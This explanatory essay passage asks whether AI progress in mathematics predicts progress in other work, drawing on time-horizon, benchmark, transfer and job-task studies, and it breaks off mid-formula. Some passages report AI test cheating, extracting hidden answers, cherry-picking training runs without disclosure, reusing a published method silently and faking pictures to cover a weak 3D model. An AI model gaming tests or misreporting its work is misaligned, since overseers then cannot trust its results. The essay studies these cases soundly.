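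The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour working week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

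Better measurements are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks*. METR therefore mostly estimates how long its new tasks would take people.

Equal proportional increases in task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement in ability.

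Cheating on tests is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. In the simple model with independent errors, a task that AI completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as one it completes half the time. The drop seems to be far larger in real offices. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in OpenAI and 9 minutes in Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.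 Those estimates were converted from a general index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Critics have also suggested that some of the real tasks were impossible, which would lower the office figures. Even so, only a very large error would close the gap.

METR's original tasks had answers that a program could check. For the November update, it added a few that need judgment. In one, which is close to the imaginary test above, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs as "borderline above" the bar, whereas a year earlier every model's designs had been "clearly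 below the bar". With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the failure to produce useful designs is evidence for fast progress only on checkable work, while the improvement over a single year is evidence for fast progress everywhere.

### Chess and Go

Computers have overtaken people at difficult mental tasks before. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Neither system went on to do office work such as accounting.

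The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He was reasoning from what chess demands of a person, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could take in only chess positions. Such a machine was about as likely to appear whether AI was advancing quickly or slowly in other fields, so by Bayes' rule its victory was almost no evidence about progress in those fields.

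AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero is a closer parallel to mathematics. In 2017 Google DeepMind used one learning method to master chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But it had to train a separate network for each game, and the network that had learned Go couldn't play chess. Google DeepMind later used a version of the same method to train AlphaProof to do mathematics in Lean. Chess, Go and Lean all have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, which fits the idea that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the result.

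Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that the 2025 olympiad gold medal differed from earlier AI successes in games such as Go and poker. Researchers would spend years on an AI that mastered one narrow domain and did little else, he wrote, but OpenAI's olympiad system was a general reasoning model. The difference is real because a language model uses the same parameters to write a proof and to draft a contract, so training on proofs can change how it drafts contracts, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

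That makes transfer possible, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another, but it doesn't show how much transfer there is. A model can attempt any task and still do many badly. In November, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

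### When forecasters expect general AI

Many professional AI forecasters changed the dates in their forecasts after the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, but mostly for reasons other than mathematics. If mathematics were strong evidence about other work, we would expect them to have given it as the reason.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most detailed forecasts, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, AI would take over its own development between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

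In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of METR's faster doubling time, the horizons of new models and how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was at coding.

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

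In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) had begun to rely less on time horizons. They pointed out that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a software engineer. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extrapolate from that.

The largest change came on 10 November, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect that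 during 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

METR's report was their biggest reason. They published ten days before the Riemann proof, so it can't have influenced them, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was already two months old. None of the six forecasting methods they summarise starts from a mathematical result, although one uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam, who reads the office data very differently, objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most important evidence from the report, so outsiders can't check the estimate behind the new dates.

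Forecasters had paid just as little attention to the olympiad a year earlier. A month after the gold medals, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) based its revised AGI timeline mainly on METR's software tasks. The time horizon on those tasks had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. He had thought 2025 might bring much faster progress, particularly on easily checked programming tasks, and concluded that it hadn't.

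The people who cite mathematics tend to be commentators such as Patel and Yudkowsky, both of whom are mainly concerned with whether AI can improve AI. Forecasters have less need to use mathematics as a proxy for this, because they can more directly measure how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own engineers and researchers.

Forecasts of general AI can also mean much less for jobs than they seem to. Cotra told the podcast 80,000 Hours about a conference panel where about seven of the ten panellists thought that AI would probably be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Later in the panel, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they quickly retreated to a weaker definition of general AI, and some said that AI more or less meets it already.

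## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other kinds of thinking?

Models that do well at mathematics may also tend to do well at other things, but that correlation would not show transfer, which is the stronger claim that training a model on mathematics makes it better at other things. Similarly, pupils who are good at mathematics are often good at languages too, but this doesn't mean that studying algebra improves their French.

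If models' mathematics and programming scores are correlated, a new model's mathematics scores can be used to guess how good it will be at programming. The correlation doesn't show that getting better at mathematics makes a model better at programming, because companies may be improving both at once. Claim 3, that the gains in mathematics will spread to other fields, is better supported if getting better at mathematics does improve a model's other skills.

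### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how language models rank on 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics is a good guide to its rank elsewhere.

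Part of the agreement is due to time because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, a 2026 phone has a better camera and a better screen than a 2016 phone, but better cameras don't cause better screens.

Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch AI can merge the benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took papers of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

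expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from the scores alone. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

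Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 and scoring other models relative to those two. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November.

### Why one number works

A model's ECI closely predicts its scores on individual benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The post also reports that the single weighted mix of benchmarks that best explains the variation in scores accounts for about half of it, with similar weights on science questions, programming and contest mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* cites conflicting results from other researchers, with one study finding a single general factor and another finding three (reasoning, comprehension and language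 modelling). It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability to meet that demand.

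Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the consequences for accountants are quite different. In the deep world, AI gets better at accounting as a by-product of getting better at proofs. In the contingent world, someone has to collect accounting tasks and train a model on them. That may happen quickly, since AI companies have a lot of money, but Epoch AI expects it to continue only as long as the investment does.

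After Epoch AI removed the common factor, a weaker pattern remained, which is some evidence for the contingent world. Models that were unusually good for their level at operating computers and at office tasks in a simulated company tended to be unusually bad at the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that showed this most strongly were all Claude models, and the five at the opposite end were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, though. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on training tasks from particular industries is stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy those tasks if ability spread by itself.

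There is also some evidence that AI abilities can carry over to very different tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that an Anthropic model completed robot tasks 20 times faster than a previous human record, and presents this as a benefit of better general-purpose models (Clark, 2026). The result doesn't show which part of the model's training helped with the robots, and there is no particular reason to think it was the mathematics.

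### The best mathematician was not the best programmer

In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI also calculates the index for single subjects. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope unchanged and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject, such as mathematics. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well at other tasks.

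OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI when it came out, at 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and its Math-ECI of 170 was also a record. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and called the model state-of-the-art at software engineering too.

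A three-point gap is small, equal to about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. On a software benchmark where Astra would score 50%, Fable 5.1 would score 56% if the benchmark's slope were as shallow as WeirdML's and 65% if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's. The leading models' general scores are also uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the gap could be partly chance.

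It is probably real all the same, because other results support it. OODA Loop reported that Astra was about level with Fable 5 on a separate coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but behind the Fable model in first place. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that Claude models had been better at software than their general level across most generations. They had been worse than that level at mathematics, but the gap was narrowing and had almost closed by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Six months later, Anthropic announced the Riemann proof. A company can evidently catch up in mathematics while keeping its lead in software, which is easier to explain if the two abilities need separate work.

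The subject indices can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Benchmarks also provide little evidence about work that is hard to mark, because every benchmark needs a scoring rule. Much of mathematics and programming can be checked automatically. A common factor among benchmarks may therefore be partly a common factor among tasks that people have found a way to score. When Hong tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own work, they still fell short of the organisation's standard for its employees.

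### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Researchers can measure transfer by training an existing model only on mathematics and testing it on something else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had been trained on general text but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

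They trained it in two ways on the same mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept the ones with correct final answers, and Qwen learned to reproduce them. For reinforcement learning, they used DeepSeekMath's method and rewarded Qwen for correct final answers. These were the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
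|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Recognising made-up information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

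The two methods improved Qwen's mathematics by similar amounts, but imitation made it worse at six of the eight other tests. It became much worse at following instructions and almost completely stopped recognising made-up information. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table.

The planning result makes transfer look larger than it probably was. Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised that score from about 11% to well over 60%, even when the imitated solutions were written without long reasoning. This is probably because the original model often failed to give its answers in the form the test required, and any of the training fixed that. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine) from 30.2 to 51.0, a gain of 20.8 points, but the gain is 9.5 points without planning. (The paper prints the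 51.0 average as 60.0, which doesn't match its own four scores.)

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. A relative gain is very large when the starting score is very low, so this index depends even more on the planning test. For reinforcement learning, the index is about 80% with the planning test included and about 15% without it.

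Still, 9.5 points is real transfer. Qwen improved by about 11 points at programming and 15 at science without training on either. It improved by less than 3 points on medical questions and less than 1 at following instructions. This is roughly what you would expect if the model had learned habits such as checking a step before going on. Those habits help with a program or a physics problem, but not with a question about a disease the model knows nothing about.

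The researchers also looked at which words the training had made more likely. Reinforcement learning mostly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many more words, including ones irrelevant to the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can improve without moving far from how it already writes. A model that imitates must also adopt another model's way of writing, and Qwen seems to have lost some of its other abilities in the process. When Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models that others had trained, the ones trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better to other tasks, whatever their size or design.

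Qwen is tiny by 2026 standards, and companies train their leading models on a mixture of subjects, so these numbers may not hold for GPT-6 or Claude. But a large improvement in mathematics led to a moderate improvement in nearby subjects and very little in some others, which is much weaker transfer than the direct form of claim 3 requires.

Transfer can be limited even within mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps and training data is probably easier to produce. In algebraic geometry, he said, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two, while a graduate student with the same knowledge would reason much further. Litt said this was only an impression. He also named number theory as a weak area, but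 ten months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in that field. Such gaps can close quickly, either because ability spreads from other areas or because someone trains the models on the missing one.

Developers need less transfer from mathematics if they can train models directly on work that has no checkable answer. For example, a lawyer can list what a good contract should do, and a second model can grade drafts against the list, with the grade serving as the reward. This can train a model to write better contracts, but only as far as the grader can tell a good contract from one that just looks good. METR's November tests, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, suggest that graders are still weak at some of the work where they are most needed.

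### The obstacles mathematics shares with other jobs

When AI systems won gold at the olympiad in July 2025, Litt argued that this didn't mean research mathematics was nearly solved. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. In a statement posted by the programmer Simon Willison, he suggested that AI couldn't yet do such research for many of the same reasons that it couldn't do many jobs:

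- long context, meaning that the work involves more material than a model can keep in view
- long-term planning
- consistency
- unclear rewards
- a lack of training data

Sixteen months before an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that such a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, though he acknowledged that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome.

If Litt was right that the obstacles are shared, the proof ought to mean that other jobs are closer to being automated too. In January he had gone further and told Epoch AI that the biggest obstacle to automating mathematics, as with everything else, was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. Once they could do software engineering on that scale, he wouldn't be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematical research. "I don't think there's anything special about math in this regard," he said.

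But it happened in the other order. By the summer of 2026, AI was completing programming tasks that would take a person about a week, as Clark reported. METR's November estimate for recent models was also about a working week, which is far short of six months, though companies' unreleased models may be further along. Mathematics does seem special, at least for now, and the way the proofs deal with Litt's obstacles suggests why.

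The Riemann proof originally had 17 million lines, far more than can fit in a model's context window, so Claude must have worked on it in pieces. Working in pieces is much easier in Lean than in most jobs, because agents can rely on checked lemmas without reading their proofs. This let the project largely avoid the difficulty of handling long context.

The same check makes consistency less important. Suppose a project has 1,000 pieces and agents get each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that every piece is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With a checker, about ten pieces fail, and the agents redo them until every piece passes. Agents working on a two-year legal dispute could also divide up the work, but if one misread a letter in the first month, no program would reject its summary of the letter.

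The rewards were also clear. Experts had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the Navier–Stokes problem had an official statement. Nobody had to decide whether these questions were worth asking or what would count as an answer. Such decisions can be a large part of a manager's job.

AI seems to have made progress on planning and on coping with a lack of data. Claude had no proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from, and a large proof needs some plan for how the pieces fit together. But Alpöge guided the approach, at least early on, and Claude could draw on a huge amount of earlier number theory. Before the proof, Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* summarised Litt's view that problems like the Riemann hypothesis need new ideas of a kind models had shown no sign of producing. Alpöge and Claude must have found whatever ideas the proof needed, but it is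 unclear how many were Claude's.

Some of the progress on long tasks should help with ordinary jobs too. When earlier models ran out of room for text in OpenAI's coding tool, they compressed everything so far into a summary, and each time they could lose a detail such as why an earlier fix had failed. OpenAI's Astra instead keeps notes and can search the older text. That would be just as useful in a legal dispute as in a proof, because notes and searches don't require a checker.

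### Can AI do AI research?

Weak transfer would matter less if AI could do AI research. When skills transfer poorly, someone has to prepare training for each new field, and an automated researcher could do much of that work. It might also find training methods that transfer better. Patel expects progress to spread indirectly in this way, through recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how far the company has moved in this direction, with staff going from writing all the code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to having agents write entire files.

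OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September the company was getting more than three days of research output from its agents for every day of human work. More output doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because agents can run many experiments that nobody needed.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing code that runs finished models for users.

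Engineers can test software, so the 25% suggests that checkable work isn't enough for a model to do well. Such code may depend heavily on the company's own systems, which are barely covered in a model's training data.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour. If the agent failed, the person has to do the whole task. At March's 23% success rate, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 hours, or about 2.8, so the agent is hardly worth using. At October's 46%, the average is about 2.1 hours, a saving of nearly 30% compared with working without the agent. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day in computing, and that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

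Those tasks are pieces of research that people had chosen. To test a whole project, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, with 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for each agent and no internet access. It compared their results with those of a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

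Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% after accounting for the slowdown. The useful part of Sol's method seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up hardly mentioned the reruns, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

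This shows a difference between AI research and proving theorems that Patel's comparison leaves out. Checking a proof in Lean gives the same result every time, so making more attempts can only help. The result of a training run depends partly on luck. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Keeping the best of thousands of attempts works well for finding a proof, but in experimental research it can mislead researchers and their employers into thinking a useless method works.

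Newer models, released while Epoch AI was finishing the work, had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Neither fully solved the task, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, though the test covers just one invention and they write that recent models do far better than models of a year earlier would have.

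Google DeepMind has made statements that are hard to reconcile. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the company's trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

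Both could be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI's help might then be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. But that doesn't explain why the October report credited computing power and investment for the one result that was above the trend. Kavukcuoglu may know of newer results, or may have been describing the company's progress favorably, as executives usually do. The October report is better evidence, because it gives measurements and a company selling AI has little to gain from announcing that AI hasn't sped up its work.

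## How close are the same systems to outperforming people at paid work?

The most direct way to test whether AI can do a job is to give it the work and judge the result as an employer would. Several groups did this with leading systems in 2026 and found success rates from about 16% to about 85%, depending on the kind of work and what counted as success.

### A research institute tests its own work

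In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. AI failed at every task he gave it, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version of the experiment in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six leading models five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find background information and use tools, as an employee would.

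Graders scored each result against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

That doesn't mean they completed 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues write that any of these results would have been rejected or sent back for changes if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

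When Astra did run a pilot experiment, it allowed the tested models so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lean rejects a proof with a serious mistake, but a badly designed experiment still produces numbers, and somebody has to notice that they are meaningless. Fable 5.1's typical failure was more obvious. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, it put far too much information into a chart, while the institute's designer drew a simple one.

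The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Epoch AI removed one clearly defined task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. The institute now partly automates that task in its daily work. The 65% therefore leaves out work that AI already does well enough. If the institute keeps removing such tasks, the average could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

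The newer models that Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short as well.

### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work. The test contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which, and a model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work is at least as good. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, and GPT-4o, an older model, got 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

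GPT-5.5 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the human's. GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3% of projects. The best result rose from 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5.

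The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* includes some of the projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude up close. Another client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree care company, timed to a recorded voice, and a third wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 was the strongest of the three new models on the floor plan, but none of its three results was good enough for a client to accept as finished.

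The kind of work explains the gap between 84.9% and 6.3% better than a stricter standard or longer projects would. Most GDPval tasks end in something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a language model can produce largely by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings, which require an agent to operate specialised software and see whether the result looks right. A stricter standard probably explains little of the gap, because both tests compare AI with a professional. The length of the projects probably explains little of it too, because models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer.

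The finding about length also limits what METR's time horizons mean for other jobs. METR's trend depends on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, which is roughly true in programming. Among the freelance projects, the models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours. A time horizon of a working week in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a week of an architect's work.

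Neither test includes much of the contact with clients that real jobs involve. An AI doing accounting work in either test, for example, would get all the receipts with the instructions instead of having to ask a client for them. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need client contact, along with physical work and anything that takes a long time to evaluate, and it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. OpenAI has acknowledged that GDPval needs to cover more industries and include more back-and-forth, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

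Progress on these tests doesn't always follow progress in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. The gap was about 45 Elo points, which means Astra's work would beat Sol's in about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

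### Who can mark the work?

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human reviewers' rate of about 3%, then used it on two new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human reviewers did, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many.

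The bathroom project shows why. GPT-5.5 submitted a 3D model that was a misshapen block without any surface detail, along with an attractive picture of a finished room that it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI is still poor at operating 3D software. If developers had used an AI judge's marks to reward GPT-5.5, they might well have taught it to fake more pictures.

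A fallible judge can still be useful. In the July tests, one agent did the work and another criticised it as a demanding client would, until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results.

Another test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by using only work that a program can mark. It has more than 1,000 tasks, collected with the help of over 250 industry experts. AI systems completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a public set of 122 tasks, such as laying out a circuit board, working out legal fees from a billing record or finding out why a payment system keeps failing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, completing 45.9% of these tasks and scoring 77.4% with partial credit.

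The best system failed more than half of these tasks even though a computer could check every answer. One reason may be a shortage of practice tasks, since a circuit board exercise takes more effort to set up than an algebra problem.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that tests like GDPval and Agents' Last Exam cover the wrong fields. Those tests cover occupations selected by their share of the economy or from an official list, but Kan and colleagues expect the most powerful AI to matter most in a few valuable fields. Their own test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance. When they released it on 1 November, the best model scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Both lost points because their safety filters block some questions about biology and hacking. The tasks are deliberately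 very hard, so a model with a low score could still be very useful in an ordinary office.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | At least as good as a professional's work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | A client would accept it as at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
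| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Technical and office tasks | A program marks the task as fully completed | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| GDPx | Very hard tasks in 11 valuable fields | Varies by field | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Research, design and analysis | Meets the whole rubric for staff | No model, with the leaders averaging 65% of items (October 2026) |

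### The part of the job that stays the same

Even a system that passed all these tests would do only part of most jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, which involve more than using a computer.

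A task that AI can't speed up, and that therefore limits the output of the whole process, is a bottleneck task. Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on a tax return: eight on calculations and forms, and two on getting receipts from the client. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes 0.8 hours and the whole return takes 2.8. The accountant can now finish 10 ÷ 2.8, or about 3.6, times as many returns. Even if the calculations took no time at all, each return would still take two hours, so output could never rise more than fivefold. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

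increase in output = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

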